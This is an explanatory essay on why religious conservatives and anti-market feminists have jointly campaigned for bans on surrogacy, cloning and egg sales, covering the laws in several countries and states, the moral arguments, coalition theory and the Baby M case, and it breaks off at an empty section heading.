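# Left-right coalitions behind bans on surrogacy, cloning and egg sales

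## The practices, the bans and the unlikely allies

Since the 1980s, religious conservatives and left-wing critics of markets in the human body have campaigned for the same bans on surrogacy, human cloning and the sale of human eggs. They agree on little else, since most of the conservatives oppose legal abortion and same-sex marriage and most of their left-wing allies support both. In 2025 a similar cross-ideological coalition began to call for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The record of the older campaigns provides a basis for judging its chances.

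### What the bans forbid

In surrogacy, a woman bears a child for others to raise. In the traditional form, a doctor inseminates her with sperm from the intended father or a donor, and she is the child's genetic mother because the egg is her own. In the gestational form, now the usual one, a clinic creates an embryo by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), using an egg from the intended mother or another woman, and places it in the surrogate's uterus, so she has no genetic tie to the child. Surrogacy is commercial if the surrogate is paid more than her expenses, and altruistic otherwise. The Baby M case of the late 1980s, which set off the first American bans, concerned a traditional surrogate who changed her mind.

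American clinics reported more than 11,500 gestational cycles in 2023, nearly seven times the 2004 figure, according to Axios' *More families turn to surrogacy, navigating uneven state laws* (2026). A cycle is an attempt, and many attempts fail. Nobody has an exact national count of surrogate births because the contracts are private and the government collects no data, according to Ma's *State lawmakers to explore banning foreign nationals from using Texas surrogates* (2026).

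Gestational surrogacy often involves a second woman, who supplies the eggs. The ovaries usually release one egg a month. To produce more, the woman injects hormones for about ten days so that a dozen or so eggs ripen together. A doctor follows their growth by ultrasound, times a last injection to finish the ripening, and then, with the woman sedated, draws the eggs out with a needle passed through the vaginal wall. In an egg sale, the woman receives more than her expenses for undergoing this, whether the eggs are for a couple's treatment or a laboratory's research.

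The best-known danger to egg donors is ovarian hyperstimulation syndrome, in which the ovaries swell and fluid leaks into the abdomen. Severe cases put women in hospital and, very rarely, kill them. In an essay for Public Discourse, Kathleen Sloan, a former board member of the National Organization for Women, the largest American feminist group, adds bleeding, infection and kidney failure, and names infertility and cancer as long-term risks. Infertility and cancer are suspected more than established, since Sloan herself complains that nobody has run the long-term studies.

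Cloning research needs far more eggs. A technician replaces the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell, and prompts the egg to divide as if fertilised. The resulting embryo has almost exactly the same genes as the person who gave the body cell. Transferring the embryo to a uterus to produce a baby is called reproductive cloning. Growing it for about five days and then removing its stem cells, which can develop into any tissue, is called research cloning, or often therapeutic cloning. Both begin with the same laboratory step. Each attempt uses up an egg, and most attempts fail. The Scottish team that produced Dolly the sheep in 1996 got one live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. The great hope of the early 2000s was to make stem cells matched to individual patients, which would have required fresh eggs for each patient, so the dispute over embryos came to include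 egg donors.

### The partners

On the conservative side, the Catholic Church has the most settled position. It opposes abortion and same-sex marriage, and its 1987 instruction on procreation rejected every reproductive technique except medical or surgical treatment of infertility itself, so it opposes IVF as well as surrogacy and cloning. *Procreation, Power and Personal Autonomy* recounts that the Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey had argued much the same in 1972. Evangelical groups share the Church's views on abortion and marriage but came to oppose IVF later and less uniformly. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, did not pass a resolution criticising IVF as clinics commonly practise it until 2024, and many evangelical couples use IVF.

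Anti-abortion organisations disagree about surrogacy. Some are abolitionist, which in this debate means they want to end all surrogacy, paid or unpaid. Texas Right to Life opposes surrogacy in all forms and also opposes freezing or destroying spare embryos, which is a standard part of IVF. Texas Alliance for Life has taken no public position on surrogacy, according to Luthra in *Why abortion opponents are turning their attention to banning surrogacy*. Right to Life of Michigan encourages people to consider altruistic surrogacy, Bridge Michigan reported.

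The allies on the left are feminists who object to commodification, the buying and selling of things they believe should not be traded. Many of them compare surrogacy to prostitution; the American essayist Katha Pollitt called it "reproductive prostitution" after the Baby M ruling. They fully support abortion rights. Ana Deram is co-president of CIAMS, a feminist coalition for the abolition of surrogacy. Speaking for herself in National Catholic Register's *How Extreme Progressivism Is Fostering Feminists’ Unlikely Alliances With Christians and Conservatives*, Deram said that other feminists often harshly attack those who work with Christian groups, inferring that they will end up fighting abortion too. Views on gay families among these feminists range from warm support to unease. Sloan, for one, backs same-sex marriage. IVF has divided them since the 1980s, when some wanted it outlawed because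 they thought it gave male doctors even more power, and others saw no reason to forbid it.

The other left-wing members of these coalitions are critics of the biotechnology industry. The Center for Genetics and Society, based in California, supports abortion rights and does not oppose IVF itself, but wants public control over reproductive and genetic technology. Environmental organisations such as Friends of the Earth took up the issue of cloning through their campaigns against genetically modified crops and patents on living things. They do not usually work on marriage or infertility treatment, though most of their supporters would side with the feminists on both.

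The Casablanca Declaration, an international appeal to abolish surrogacy, shows how odd these alliances can be. Its founders are mostly committed Christians, but its spokeswoman, Olivia Maurel, is a feminist and an atheist who was born to a surrogate. At a private audience in April 2024, she told Pope Francis that she disagreed with 95% of what the Church teaches.

Abortion is the obvious issue for opponents to use to split such a partnership, because the partners disagree about it. Sloan describes opponents trying this in 2011, at a Harvard screening of a documentary about egg sellers by Jennifer Lahl, a nurse who opposes abortion. People whom Sloan took for plants from the fertility industry accused Lahl of a hidden anti-abortion agenda. Sloan stood up, said she was strongly pro-choice and endorsed the film. By her account, the audience fell silent and then discussed the medical risks.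 The two later campaigned together, and in May 2015 they were among those who launched Stop Surrogacy Now, an international campaign whose members include both supporters and opponents of abortion rights.

IVF may divide the coalition more, because it is popular and gestational surrogacy depends on it. Mary Ziegler, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Luthra that groups like Texas Right to Life are using hostility to surrogacy to build hostility to IVF. That is an outsider's reading of their motives, but it fits what Texas Right to Life openly says about embryos. A feminist who wants to protect women from contracts has no reason to want infertility clinics closed.

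### The opponents

Feminists also lead the case for allowing surrogacy. They argue that the right to carry a child under contract follows from "my body, my choice", and that a ban replaces the woman's judgement with the state's. Gilroy (2022), in *"Wombs for Rent" or Bodily Autonomy*, traces the split to Baby M and argues that most mainstream American feminists then abandoned the subject. Gilroy considers the campaigners behind Stop Surrogacy Now unrepresentative of feminist thought in the United States. If Gilroy is right, the left half of the coalition speaks for a minority within its own camp, and helps conservatives more by lending credibility than by delivering votes. This is less true in parts of Europe, where feminist opposition is stronger.

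Would-be parents have the most at stake. Gay male couples need a surrogate to have a child genetically related to one of them. Most of the interest groups involved in passing permissive state laws in America over the past decade have been gay-rights organisations, according to work by the law professor Courtney Joslin that Gilroy cites. Infertile couples do not consistently side with the left. The Texas Tribune interviewed Angie Koriakos, a Dallas mother who, as a Christian, rejects abortion for herself. Her surrogacy contract ruled it out, and she describes her daughter's birth to a surrogate as God's work. Another mother, Katie Blackwood, lost her uterus and ovaries to cancer treatment at 28 and plans to have a second child through a Texas agency. Limits on commercial surrogacy could make that harder, as could the ban on donated eggs and sperm that the state Republican platform proposes.

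Clinics, agencies, brokers and lawyers earn their living from these arrangements and lobby to protect them, often by appealing to patients' autonomy. Scientists and patient groups have little interest in surrogacy and oppose only half of the proposed ban on cloning. Ahead of a United Nations meeting, 63 science academies called for a worldwide ban on reproductive cloning but insisted that research cloning stay legal, as Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN*.

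### Where the bans stand

A legislature can ban only paid surrogacy or all surrogacy, and it can ban only the birth of a cloned child or the making of any cloned embryo. The position in early December 2026 was as follows, with the year of each law in brackets.

| Place | Paid surrogacy | Unpaid surrogacy | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Ban (1994) | Ban (1994) | Ban (2004) | Ban on cloning for therapy (2004) |
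| Italy | Ban (2004), extended abroad (2024) | Ban (2004), extended abroad (2024) | Ban (2004) | Ban (2004) |
| Germany | Ban (1990) | Ban (1990) | Ban (1990) | Ban (1990) |
| Spain | Contracts void (2006) | Contracts void (2006) | Ban (1995) | Legal under licence (2007) |
| Slovakia | Constitutional ban (2025) | Constitutional ban (2025) | Ban (2005) | Ban (2005) |
| United States, federal law | No ban | No ban | No ban | No ban, but limits on funding |
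| Louisiana | Ban (2016) | Legal for married heterosexual couples using their own eggs and sperm | No ban; a 1999 law lapsed in 2003 | No ban, but no state money (2008) |
| Nebraska | Contracts void (1988) | No statute | No ban | No ban, but no state money (2008) |
| Arizona | Ban on paper (1989) | Ban on paper (1989) | Ban (2010) | Ban (2010) |
| Michigan | Legal since 2025; ban from 1988 | Legal | Ban (1998) | Ban (1998) |
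| California | Legal | Legal | Ban (1997) | Legal, with constitutional protection (2004) |

Surrogacy bans vary in severity. A German doctor who performs a surrogacy procedure risks up to three years in prison, but the surrogate and the intended parents face no penalty, according to Germany's answers to a Council of Europe questionnaire. Spain has no such offence, but it has stopped its embassies from registering children born to surrogates abroad. In Louisiana, anyone who enters an arrangement outside the 2016 law risks civil and criminal penalties, according to Creative Family Connections' *Surrogacy in Louisiana*. The same contract may be routine in neighbouring states.

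The American entries on cloning follow *State Laws on Human Cloning* (2015), a survey by The New Atlantis, a conservative journal that opposes both reproductive and research cloning. The survey counted seven states that clearly banned all human cloning and ten that banned only reproductive cloning. Some of the states that permit research cloning have restricted the egg trade. California generally banned paying women who provide eggs for research until its legislature lifted the ban in 2019, and Missouri's constitution outlaws buying or selling eggs for stem cell research.

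Washington has approached surrogacy through immigration policy. The White House's executive order of 6 August 2026, *Continuing to Protect the Meaning and Value of American Citizenship*, tells federal agencies not to issue citizenship papers to a child when neither parent is a citizen and the parents paid a surrogate in the United States. The order leaves the surrogacy contract legal, and Axios' *Trump targets birth tourism and citizenship in new executive orders* (2026) predicted a court challenge. Elsewhere, governments have moved towards bans in 2026. Chile's legislature approved one in January, according to Statement's *States Led by Italy, Chile Seek Temporary International Surrogacy Ban*. In November the government of Georgia, a destination for foreign couples, was planning another, according to O'Reilly's *Intending parents left 'distressed' as Georgia plans surrogacy ban* (2026).

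### Three tests of a coalition

Judging these campaigns requires asking whether a coalition formed, whether it won a law and whether the law lasted, because success on one doesn't guarantee success on the others.

Stop Surrogacy Now is clearly a coalition, since people from both camps joined one campaign with a single demand. The evidence for a coalition is often weaker. Two groups may testify for the same bill on the same day without having spoken to each other, and a ban may have passed only because one camp had a majority. Readers therefore cannot tell from the table alone which bans a coalition won.

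Congress has never banned reproductive cloning, although hardly anyone in American politics has defended it. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, several bills had failed by 2005, including some written to stop research cloning as well and others written to protect it.

Michigan's ban on paid surrogacy stood from 1988 until its repeal took effect in April 2025. During that time, the technology, the typical surrogate and the typical client all changed. Louisiana's cloning law expired on schedule because nobody renewed it. Arizona's surrogacy ban has survived, though legislators introduced a repeal bill, *gestational surrogacy; agreements*, in the Arizona Legislature (2026). ASRM's *Surrogacy Laws By State* records that the state's courts grant parentage orders to couples whose surrogacy contracts they will not enforce.

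## Finding an objection that both sides can sign

How long a ban lasts depends partly on why its supporters wanted it. Someone who opposes paid surrogacy because surrogates are poor has no objection when the surrogate is comfortably off, but someone who believes children should come only from marriage will object whatever she earns. Both can vote for the same bill, and their reasons start to matter when somebody proposes an exception, an extension or a repeal.

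Most objections to surrogacy, cloning and egg sales rest on five grounds. Critics on the left mainly argue that such sales coerce the seller or corrupt the thing sold. Religious conservatives mainly appeal to the moral status of the embryo and to the tie between procreation and marriage. People in both camps appeal to the child's interest in the woman who gave birth to it.

### Coercion and corruption

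The philosopher Michael Sandel distinguishes two objections to markets, coercion and corruption. *Surrogacy and the Politics of Commodification* (Scott 2009) found that opponents of surrogacy used both in the Baby M case.

The coercion objection holds that a sale is fair only if the seller chose it freely and knew what she was agreeing to. Objectors argue that dire need, gross inequality or ignorance often prevents this when women bear children or supply eggs for money. The political philosopher Michael Walzer calls bargains made under dire need "desperate exchanges", a phrase that Baughman's *In Search of Common Ground* brings into the surrogacy debate. The argument from ignorance would apply to rich women as well as poor ones. In Baby M, the New Jersey Supreme Court reasoned that a woman who promises before the birth to give up her child cannot make an informed decision.

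The argument is weak where it moves from defective consent to a ban. An article in the American socialist magazine *Against the Current* (1987) called surrogacy a new form of exploitation but asked only that courts refuse to enforce the contracts and let the mother keep her right to custody. A ban also leaves a poor woman as poor as she was. The legal scholar Radin (1987), in *Market-Inalienability*, calls this the double bind, because allowing the sale may deepen women's oppression, while forbidding it keeps some of them in circumstances they consider worse. Radin concluded that justice requires a redistribution of wealth and power, and that in the meantime lawmakers have to judge each kind of sale separately. Radin also noted that surrogates had not so far tended to be the poorest women, so the double bind may be less severe in surrogacy than in prostitution.

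The corruption objection applies even when the seller is rich and well informed. Its premise is that buying and selling is the wrong way to value some things, including children, pregnancies and parts of the body. *No Money Allowed* quotes Sandel's description of the fear that organ sales promote "a degrading, objectifying view of the human person, as a collection of spare parts".

Radin's version of the argument rests on the difference between things that money can replace and things that make someone the person she is. Radin argued that putting a price on bodily integrity or parenthood means treating it as detachable from the person, and that this habit can spread. If babies were openly traded, parents could hardly help wondering what their own children would sell for, and the children would wonder too. Radin's remedy is "market-inalienability", under which people may give a thing away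 but not sell it. Radin would therefore ban the sale of babies and, provisionally, paid surrogacy, but would let women act as unpaid surrogates and recover their reasonable expenses.

Elizabeth Anderson's "Is Women's Labor a Commodity?" (1990) reaches a similar result from a theory of parental love. On this view, parents hold their rights over a child in trust for the child. A surrogate who gives up those rights for money uses them for her own gain, and the couple who pay her treat the child as something like property. Joseph's *Reproduction* (2002), a summary of the article for a college course, lists three wrongs that Anderson sees in the treatment of the surrogate. The contract requires her to suppress any love for the child, the agency dismisses her changing feelings about the pregnancy, and the agency exploits her generosity, since she offers a gift and gets only a commercial exchange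 in return. Anderson would make the contracts unenforceable and subject the agencies to criminal penalties.

Critics reply that plenty of other paid work uses the body and requires people to control their feelings. In *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor*, Debra Satz uses "asymmetry thesis" for the belief that a market in pregnancy is worse than other labour markets. She denies that pregnancy is special in itself, but defends a version of the thesis because she thinks the trade reinforces women's unequal position. Her objection therefore depends on social conditions, as the coercion objection does.

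Coercion is the easier objection for a broad coalition to accept, because it requires no particular view of what pregnancy means. Phillips (2017) reports that the philosopher Vida Panitch separates exploitation from commodification for a related reason, which is that complaints about exploitation need not sound moralising, as complaints about commodification tend to. The drawback is that better pay and independent legal advice might answer the coercion objection. They would not answer the corruption objection, but that objection depends on a view of the body that many liberals reject.

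### The child, the embryo and marriage

The argument from the child's interest holds that pregnancy creates a bond between woman and child, and that adults should not plan to break it for their own benefit. Adoption also breaks the bond, but as a remedy for a child who already needs a home. The argument applies whether or not the surrogate is paid, and regardless of the intended parents' sexual orientation. Sloan writes in Public Discourse that every member of Stop Surrogacy Now opposes severing the "primordial bond between mother and child". On the conservative side, Allen argues in the Harvard Journal of Law & Public Policy that surrogacy trivialises the bond, and also makes a case for the "inalienability" of the womb. Allen thanks Jennifer Lahl for her comments on the article.

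There is little evidence that separation harms the child. Susan Golombok's team at Cambridge followed a small group of British children born through surrogacy until they were 20 and found them about as well adjusted as other young adults. Opponents can argue instead that separation violates the child's rights. That argument does not depend on measurable harm, but they then have to persuade people who do not already believe in such a right.

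The two remaining grounds appear in their fullest form in the Vatican's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (Ratzinger and Bovone, 1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*. Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, and Bovone signed it for the Church's doctrinal office. They argue that fertilisation starts a new human life, which belongs to neither parent and has its own genetic programme. They concede that no experiment can detect a soul and that the Church has not committed itself to a philosophical claim on the point, but they ask how a human individual could fail to be a human person. They conclude that everyone must treat the embryo as a person from conception, so researchers may not destroy it for the good of others, clinics may not freeze it or throw it away, and its parents cannot consent to any of this on its behalf. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's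 *Dignitas Personae* (2008) restated the principle. It also condemns abortion, so a feminist who supports abortion rights cannot accept it.

The argument from marriage does not depend on the death of embryos. Ratzinger and Bovone hold that sex between husband and wife unites the couple and is open to new life, and that nobody may deliberately separate the two. Contraception separates them by removing the openness to life, and IVF does so by producing a life without the union. They also hold that a child should come from its parents' love, not a technician's work, and that marriage gives nobody a right to a child. They therefore reject even what they call the "simple case", in which a couple use their own egg and sperm and lose no embryos. In their view, using a surrogate or an egg donor also violates the spouses' exclusive right to become parents through each other. They define a surrogate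 by her pledge to hand over the baby, without mentioning a fee.

They ask the law to ban only some of what they consider immoral. They want it to prohibit surrogacy, embryo banks and insemination with a dead man's sperm, to punish the destruction of embryos, and never to legalise egg or sperm donation between people who are not married to each other. They do not call for a ban on IVF between spouses, and they accept that the law must sometimes tolerate what it cannot forbid without causing a greater evil. Even so, such a law would end most IVF in its present form.

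In January 2024, Pope Francis called for a worldwide ban on surrogacy, according to Our Sunday Visitor's *Church’s surrogacy teaching rooted in the primacy of the rights*. A feminist critic of markets could accept most of his words, as Catholic Review reported them. He condemned the exploitation of the mother's material needs and said that a child is a gift and never the basis of a commercial contract. But the two sides mean different things by "gift". Radin means something one person may give another without payment, so a woman may carry a child for her sister. The Church teaches that God gives the child to its parents, and it considers unpaid surrogacy wrong too.

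### Five grounds against eight practices

The grid below shows how each ground applies on its own, as its main authors state it. "No objection" means only that the ground gives no reason for a ban. The last row concerns a couple who use their own eggs and sperm.

| Practice | Coercion | Corruption | Child's tie to birth mother | Status of the embryo | Procreation in marriage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
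| Paid surrogacy | Ban if surrogates are needy or ill-informed | Ban | Ban | Ban if clinics freeze or discard embryos | Ban |
| Unpaid surrogacy | No objection | No objection | Ban | Ban if clinics freeze or discard embryos | Ban |
| Surrogacy for gay couples | Same as for other couples | Same as for other couples | Ban | Ban if clinics freeze or discard embryos | Ban |
| Reproductive cloning | Objection only to how clinics get the eggs | Ban | No objection if the birth mother raises the child | Ban if embryos die in the process | Ban |
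| Research cloning | Objection only to how laboratories get the eggs | Objection only to egg sales and patents on embryos | No objection | Ban | Ban |
| Paid eggs for research | Ban if sellers are needy or ill-informed | Ban | No objection | Ban if researchers make embryos | Ban if researchers make embryos |
| Paid eggs for fertility treatment | Ban if sellers are needy or ill-informed | Ban | No objection | Ban if clinics freeze or discard embryos | Ban |
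| IVF | No objection | No objection | No objection | Ban if clinics freeze or discard embryos | Always wrong, but no explicit demand for a ban |

Critics of markets and defenders of marriage agree most firmly on paid surrogacy. Both want to ban it, and the child's interest is a reason they share. They also both oppose paying women for eggs, at least for fertility treatment, although the Church would forbid unpaid donation too.

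On reproductive cloning, both camps object to manufacturing a child. *Fusion Biopolitics*, an early 2002 article in The Nation, describes the left's fear that a cloned child would become "the ultimate shopping experience", ordered to specification and bought. According to the article, many members of Congress opposed the birth of a clone only because the technique was unsafe. Their support was less reliable, because they would have had no reason to keep a ban if scientists had made cloning safe.

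Unpaid surrogacy divides the left. Radin considered banning it, partly because it may reinforce the idea that women exist to serve others, and partly because couples who can get a genetically related child may not adopt. She decided that a total ban was too utopian while people still feel they need genetic offspring. Feminist abolitionists go further and argue that upbringing, as well as poverty, can coerce women. In *Reproductive Gifts and Gift Giving*, Raymond (1990) criticises the praise of altruism itself and describes how the broker Noel Keane used it for commercial ends in "A Special Lady", a video often shown to teenage girls. According to McKinnon in *Issues in Political Theory*, Anderson similarly argues that surrogates' motives are often ones that women acquire under patriarchy. A feminist who accepts this argument can support a total ban, but the argument is risky for her because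 opponents can use it to discount many other choices that women make, including choices about abortion.

Only the objection based on marriage treats gay couples differently from anyone else. A law like Louisiana's, which bans surrogacy for them but allows it for married heterosexuals, gives the left-wing partners nothing they asked for and does not satisfy Catholic teaching either. The partners cannot work together on IVF, and they also disagree about research cloning. The conservative objections require a permanent ban on research cloning, whereas the left's worries about eggs and patents support a moratorium or tight regulation. This disagreement became the central dispute in Congress.

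Stop Surrogacy Now seems to have drafted its common platform with these limits in mind. Sloan's list of nine shared objections covers commodification, exploitation, health risks, trafficking, "designer" children and the bond with the mother. It omits the embryo and marriage, and its item on buying children explicitly applies to both heterosexual and homosexual buyers.

### Can agreement last without shared reasons?

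In the 1990s, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of bargain an incompletely theorized agreement. People who disagree about first principles can still agree on a particular outcome and leave the principles out of it. Two people can support the same law protecting an endangered species, one because the species is useful to humans and the other because God created it. Sunstein thought such agreements valuable in a divided society, partly because they avoid telling the losers that their deepest beliefs are wrong. But they are weak when a new case arises, because the parties never agreed on a reason that would settle it. For example, a ban written for traditional surrogacy, in which the surrogate is the genetic mother, offers little guidance when she is not.

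Historical evidence suggests that a coalition can even benefit when its members have different reasons for supporting the same cause. In their research review *Social movement coalitions*, Van Dyke and Amos (2017) describe Jeffrey Haydu's study of the American campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drink, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's duty to protect the household. Haydu concluded that these separate interpretations made a broader coalition possible. But none of the three groups saw another's main cause as an attack on its own rights, whereas feminists see the campaign against abortion that way.

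John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked what would make agreement between people of different faiths and philosophies stable. In an overlapping consensus, each group endorses the same principles as morally right, for reasons found within its own beliefs. In a truce, or modus vivendi, each group complies because it is not strong enough to get its way. Rawls's example of a truce was religious toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when either side would have suppressed the other if it could. The test is whether a group would keep the agreement after becoming dominant. Rawls was writing about the basic principles of a society, so the test applies to a single statute only by analogy. Catholics and feminists each think it morally wrong to sell a child, and neither would legalise the trade after gaining power. The understanding that the coalition will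 leave IVF and abortion alone is much closer to a truce, because the feminists know that a stronger conservative partner would have principled reasons to end it.

The advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientist Paul Sabatier developed from the late 1980s, leads to a less hopeful prediction. Sabatier divided political beliefs into three layers. The deep core contains basic values, such as the relative importance of liberty and tradition, and changes about as rarely as a person's religion. The policy core applies those values to one field, for instance to the question of whether women or the state should control reproduction. Secondary beliefs concern details such as penalties, budgets and procedures, and people give these up first. In Sabatier's account, durable coalitions share a policy core and coordinate for a decade or more. Feminists and Catholics share one conclusion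 about surrogacy but disagree on most of the policy core. They should therefore compromise easily on fines or allowable expenses, but find it hard to compromise on embryos or to remain allies after the vote.

### Feminists and conservatives against pornography

The closest test of these predictions comes from the sociologist Nancy Whittier. Feminists and conservatives both campaigned against pornography in the United States in the 1980s, and scholars often cited them as the one coalition between ideological opponents. In *Rethinking Coalitions*, Whittier checked this claim against records that included every congressional hearing on pornography from 1981 to 1991, outside groups' briefs in Supreme Court cases on the subject, and papers on the commission that reported to Attorney General Edwin Meese. Whittier recorded who testified and read selected hearings closely to see how witnesses described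 their aims and their connections with each other.

Whittier found that the feminist and conservative movements had not formed a coalition. They had no earlier ties or overlapping networks, and they did not develop a common way of presenting the issue or coordinate their strategy. Conservatives objected to lust and to sex outside marriage and wanted stronger obscenity laws, while feminists objected on different grounds and sought different legislation. The two sides met occasionally, mostly because they were pursuing the same goal at the same hearings and legislatures, and they kept much of their limited cooperation partial or hidden. Whittier calls this a "collaborative adversarial relationship", in which the parties share a goal on one issue while continuing to oppose each other's wider movements.

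Whittier argues that such relationships are unstable because activists who work with opponents risk their reputation among their allies. They protect themselves by keeping contacts quiet or by working through different politicians in different places. The strain is greater if one movement is much stronger. The relationship may last while the issue is unresolved. Once the issue is settled, often on the stronger side's terms, or loses public attention, the two sides may go back to being simply opponents, which is essentially what happened over pornography. Whittier thinks such a relationship could become a full coalition only if participants changed their ideology or broke with their own movements.

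Feminists who worked with conservatives could face harsh personal attacks from other feminists, as they did in Indianapolis. In 1984 the city passed an ordinance, drafted by the feminists Catharine MacKinnon and Andrea Dworkin, that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights. A Republican mayor, a Republican politician named Beulah Coughenour and local conservative activists led the effort to pass it. The courts struck the ordinance down. According to Public Seminar's *When did coalitional organizing between feminists and conservative women become impossible?* (2018), other feminists called the ordinance's feminist supporters censors, "anti-sex" and, worst of all in the Reagan years, conservatives.

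Cooperation went better on violence against women. Whittier's later book, *Frenemies*, compares the pornography campaigns with policy on child sexual abuse and with the Violence Against Women Act of 1994. Smith College's *Uniting Foes Through Shared Goals* summarises one finding, that feminists and conservatives found common ground on domestic violence only after it had become accepted as a matter of criminal justice. Both could support punishing a violent crime without agreeing on what causes it. This fits Sunstein's idea well and suggests that a campaign gains from describing the harm in terms that are not specific to either partner.

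Other research on coalitions mostly supports Whittier's pessimism, but it also suggests what might overcome the difficulty. Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke, whom Whittier cites, compared many case studies and found that coalitions needed either compatible ideologies or a common threat, and that even a threat did not unite groups with very different ideologies. Van Dyke and Amos reconcile this with the clean-food campaign by arguing that groups in a loose or temporary alliance can differ more than groups that work together closely. Personal ties matter a great deal, particularly ties to people whom both sides know and trust. Five activists' connections, together with past collaborations, explained which organisations joined a coalition against the Iraq war. Van Dyke and Amos argue that commitment and trust, which develop as partners work together, also help a coalition survive. Sloan and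 Lahl had built both over several years of travelling together and producing a documentary. But a friendship between two campaigners does not commit their movements to cooperating, and it may end when either of them retires.

### Five tests for a coalition

The grid, the theories and the pornography campaigns suggest five questions to ask about any alliance of this kind.

1. Shared scope: do the partners want to ban the same acts? If one of them wants to go further, the others need to know whether it has accepted the narrower ban or is treating it as a first step.
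2. Shared duration: what would lead each partner to drop its support? Proof of safety, better pay for surrogates or a source of stem cells that needs no eggs could satisfy one partner and leave another's objection untouched.
3. Rival loyalties: what does a member lose among her own friends by cooperating? The cost rises when opponents have a wedge issue such as abortion, and when one partner's wider movement is gaining power at the expense of the other's.
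4. Who speaks for the cause: does each camp have a spokesperson its own side trusts, and do they all use the objection they share? Scott suggests that women's groups may have lost interest in surrogacy because anti-abortion campaigners had taken up their arguments.
5. Who gains from repeal: which people would profit from ending the ban, and will anyone with as much at stake still be defending it in ten years? The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that a few people with large stakes organise more easily than many people with small ones. Surrogacy fits the pattern, since most voters who dislike it would lose little if it became legal.

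## Winning a ban after a scandal: Baby M and the American surrogacy laws

According to Scott, no American state had a statute regulating surrogacy when the Baby M case became national news. By December 1987, legislators in 27 states had introduced 70 surrogacy bills, and many of the laws that followed banned or restricted the practice. Feminists and religious conservatives both campaigned for such laws. Their campaign is easiest to follow in New York, where the legislature first considered a bill to permit surrogacy but eventually passed a ban.

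### The contract and the two rulings

In February 1985 William Stern, a biochemist, signed a contract with Mary Beth Whitehead, a housewife with two children. Whitehead would conceive by artificial insemination with his sperm, bear the child and give it up, and his wife Elizabeth, a doctor, would adopt it. Elizabeth Stern had learned that she might have multiple sclerosis and feared that pregnancy could leave her blind or paralysed. William Stern had lost most of his family in the Holocaust and wanted to continue his bloodline. He agreed to pay Whitehead $10,000 when she handed over the baby. In a separate contract, he agreed to pay $7,500 to Noel Keane's agency, the Infertility Center of New York, which had introduced them.

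The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Matter of Baby M* (1988) describes what followed. Whitehead gave birth on 27 March 1986 and handed the girl over to the Sterns three days later. The next day she went to their home and told them she could not live without her baby. They feared she would kill herself, so they let her take the child for a week, but she did not return the baby. When police arrived with a court order, somebody passed the baby through a window to Whitehead's husband, who fled with her. The family went to Florida and spent three months moving between about twenty hotels, motels and homes. In telephone calls that Stern recorded, Whitehead threatened to kill herself and the child, and to accuse him falsely of molesting her other daughter. Florida police eventually took the baby by force from her grandparents' house.

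The trial took 32 days in early 1987. Judge Harold Sorkow upheld the contract, ended Whitehead's parental rights and immediately allowed Elizabeth Stern to adopt the girl. Sorkow reasoned that the adoption laws did not apply because the legislature had not been thinking of surrogacy when it wrote them.

In February 1988 the state's Supreme Court reversed most of this. It was a crime in New Jersey to pay for an adoption. The contract described the $10,000 as compensation for services, and Elizabeth Stern had not signed it, presumably to avoid breaking the law against baby-selling. But Whitehead would have received only $1,000 for a stillborn child, and nothing if it had died before the fourth month of pregnancy, although she would have performed the same services. The judges concluded from these terms that William Stern was buying a child, or at least paying the mother to give up her claim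 to her. They also found that the contract conflicted with state law on parental rights. A court could end a mother's rights against her will only if she had abandoned or seriously neglected her child, and a mother who agreed to a private adoption could change her mind.

The judges found that the woman's consent before the birth was uninformed. They argued that her decision afterwards was less than voluntary, because she had signed a contract, could be sued and might lose $10,000. They added that her consent was irrelevant anyway, since an employer may not pay even a willing worker less than the minimum wage, and some things should not be for sale at all. The ruling thus endorsed both the coercion and the corruption objections, and campaigners who made either one could quote it.

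The ruling was narrower than a ban. The judges did not object to unpaid surrogacy if the woman remained free to keep the child, and they said the legislature could change the law to permit the contracts. They restored Whitehead as the legal mother but left the girl with the Sterns because they thought she would be better off there. According to Scott, the girl reportedly had Whitehead's parental rights terminated when she became an adult so that Elizabeth Stern could adopt her.

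### How feminists came to oppose surrogacy

Feminists disagreed about the case at first, including members of the New Jersey branch of the National Organization for Women. The psychologist Phyllis Chesler, in *On the Proposed Legalization of Commercial Surrogacy* (2020), recalls organising demonstrations for Whitehead outside the courthouse and hearing objections from "many a good feminist". They warned her that if Whitehead could break her contract, nobody would trust a woman's word again, and they argued that a right to abortion implied a right to rent out one's womb. Chesler suspected some of them of class prejudice, because the Sterns had advanced degrees and Whitehead's husband was a sanitation worker.

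The expert witnesses' testimony changed many minds. Experts criticised Whitehead for the way she played patty-cake and for offering the baby a stuffed panda when, in their view, pots and pans would have been better. One diagnosed her with narcissistic personality disorder, partly because she dyed her hair. On the last day of testimony, a group of prominent women published a letter supporting her, titled "By These Standards We Are All Unfit Mothers". Scott puts the number of signatories at 124 and Chesler at 135.

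As the letter's title suggests, much of the anger was about custody. By then, most states had stopped presuming that young children belong with their mothers and had told judges to decide by the child's best interests. Feminists argued that this favoured fathers, who usually had more money. Chesler had published a book on the subject in 1986 and saw Baby M as another such case. This grievance united feminists quickly, but it was a weak basis for a general ban because it does not arise when a surrogate gives up the child willingly.

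Scott was puzzled that so few feminists dissented publicly after the trial. She borrows the economist Timur Kuran's idea of a reputational cascade, in which people with doubts keep quiet because disagreeing with the dominant opinion could hurt their reputations, and their silence makes that opinion look more popular than it is. Defending surrogacy in 1987 could make a feminist look like an ally of brokers and rich fathers. The explanation is plausible, but Scott's main evidence is that feminists were divided at first and united later. Some may have changed their minds, as Chesler says many did. A few feminists, including the legal scholar Lori Andrews, defended the contracts openly.

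### The bishops, the feminists and Jeremy Rifkin

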